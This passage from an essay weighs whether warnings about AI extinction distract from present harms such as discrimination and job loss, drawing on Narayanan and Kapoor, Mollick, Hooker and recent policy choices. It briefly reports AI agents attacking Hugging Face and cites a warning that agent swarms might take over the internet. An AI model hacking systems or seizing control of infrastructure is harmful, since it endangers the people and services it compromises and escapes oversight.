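Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, agrees that people should worry about an apocalypse, but he said in an interview with Mills (2026), in *Wharton's Mollick*, that the focus on existential risk was "stealing all the attention". He would like governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and thinks nobody will discuss such choices if the public conversation is only about whether AI will kill everyone.

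Coxon's resignation counts against the view that the alarm is a marketing device. He said it was not a stunt, and that executives who sound calm in public express fear in private. If that is true, they are understating their fears. But he is only one witness, and some executives may well exaggerate for commercial reasons while others hold back. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people have considered only two possibilities, that the danger is real or that the warnings are insincere. They think the warnings are sincere but mistaken.

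The motive behind the warnings doesn't settle whether they crowd out other subjects, since honest warnings could do so and a cynical campaign could fail to. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, makes a version of the argument that doesn't require anyone to be lying. He thinks the industry has persuaded the public that its own technologists are the people to ask about AI, so interviewers respond to a frightening probability with shock instead of asking where the number came from.

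Whether extinction crowds out other subjects depends partly on whose attention is at stake. The general public may pay too little attention to AI for much crowding out to occur, since a person who never thought about AI before hearing about Coxon was not thinking about biased hiring software either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in Gallup's polls only about half a per cent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem. Many more say they are worried when a pollster asks about AI specifically. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues found the same gap for extinction.

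Researchers can test part of the argument by showing headlines about extinction to a random subset of participants, then asking all participants how much they worry about discrimination or lost jobs. This measures readers' worries soon after reading. Mollick's complaint is mainly about public debate and policy, and the experiment does not measure which stories editors leave out or which bills legislators drop.

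News coverage provides some indirect evidence about competition for attention. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the agents' attack on Hugging Face received far less coverage than Coxon's prediction of extinction. They don't find this surprising, since hacking is in the news every day and this incident harmed no ordinary people as far as anyone knew. The comparison shows that a prediction of extinction makes a better news story than an actual security failure. But the attack came to light weeks before Coxon resigned, so his prediction can't have displaced it from the news. Safety researchers also wanted the public to hear about the attack.

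The critics got more airtime after Coxon's posts. Sara Hooker, a researcher formerly at Google, told NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that the real dangers include misinformation and AI agents with access to people's bank accounts. She also objected that a few large companies were proposing a slowdown on everyone else's behalf, which would leave other people with less access to the technology. Gebru appeared on CNN and, according to Fakti, urged citizens to help decide what to build and who should answer for it.

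This fits Häggström's suggestion that interest in one field can increase interest in both. It also gives Ball some support, because the critics had to discuss extinction before anything else. Hooker's views on access appeared under a headline about extinction, and Mollick's first question was about the researchers raising the alarm.

A good test would compare coverage of subjects such as algorithmic discrimination before and after 8 September, both in countries where Coxon's resignation was widely reported and in one where few outlets reported it. If coverage fell only where the resignation was widely reported, the distraction argument would be much stronger. Even then, the effect on policy might be small. When Understanding AI reported on the episode, the US House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess, which held up bills on both extinction and discrimination.

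### Warnings that lead to nothing

The last step of the distraction argument assumes that attention produces action, which Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to doubt. In 2019 experts reporting to the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after COVID-19, governments paid for only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that voters reward politicians for relief but not for preparation.

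If they are right, catastrophic-risk researchers should not expect 170 million views to produce a policy, and present harms have one political advantage because their victims exist and can vote. Slow harms have a different difficulty, because people get used to gradual changes. For example, chatbots send fewer readers to news sites than search engines did, which speeds up the decline of journalism. Narayanan and Kapoor accept Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk as a description of such harms.

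Their position combines views from both fields. They agree with safety researchers that society spends far too little on preventing pandemics and large-scale cyberattacks, and they take seriously Dario Amodei's warning that swarms of agents might take over the internet. But they reject longtermism and the case for existential risk from AI. They also object to calling AI-assisted pandemics an "AI safety" problem for alignment researchers, because they think AI amplifies dangers that already existed. On this view, the best protection against an AI-designed virus might be the same vaccines and surveillance used against natural ones. Better alignment would still help somewhat, since a chatbot that refuses to assist a terrorist makes an attack harder.

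They would therefore group risks by the evidence for them and the institutions that can reduce them. A hospital's pandemic preparations and a bank's defences against hackers belong to neither AI ethics nor AI safety.

### Institutions that have to choose a scope

An institute has a fixed number of staff and must decide what they work on, even if attention may grow to cover both fields. Ahmed criticised the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 for leaving out errors that had denied people state benefits and mistranslations that had led to refugees losing their asylum claims. She exaggerated when she described the summit as concerned with a future hundreds of years away, since many of the people worried about advanced AI expected it within decades, but her criticism of what the summit left out does not depend on the date.

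In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain's equality and data protection regulators still cover discrimination, but neither exists to test the most advanced models before release. The institute can test models at that stage, but it will not be looking for a kind of harm that the regulators may find only later. By contrast, the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk from general-purpose models to include harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health and security.

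Neither decision shows whether AI ethics and catastrophic-risk research are one problem or two. An institute with a narrow focus can work well if others cover the rest, and a broad definition may have little effect if all the staff are experts on cyberattacks.

Campaigners face the same choice. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in the spring before Coxon resigned, argues that the movement has relied too long on private meetings with executives and officials, and that gaining public support may mean giving up some control over its message. People who distrust AI because of jobs, schools or a nearby data centre would bring their own demands.

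People with different concerns about AI could still support the same measures. Understanding AI notes that Americans already object to the mass construction of data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the few who call AI the country's biggest problem have similarly immediate concerns in mind. Residents worried about their water supply and people who want to slow the training of more powerful models could both support a ban on a new data centre. If the company then builds it two hundred miles away, the residents get what they wanted but the training still goes ahead.
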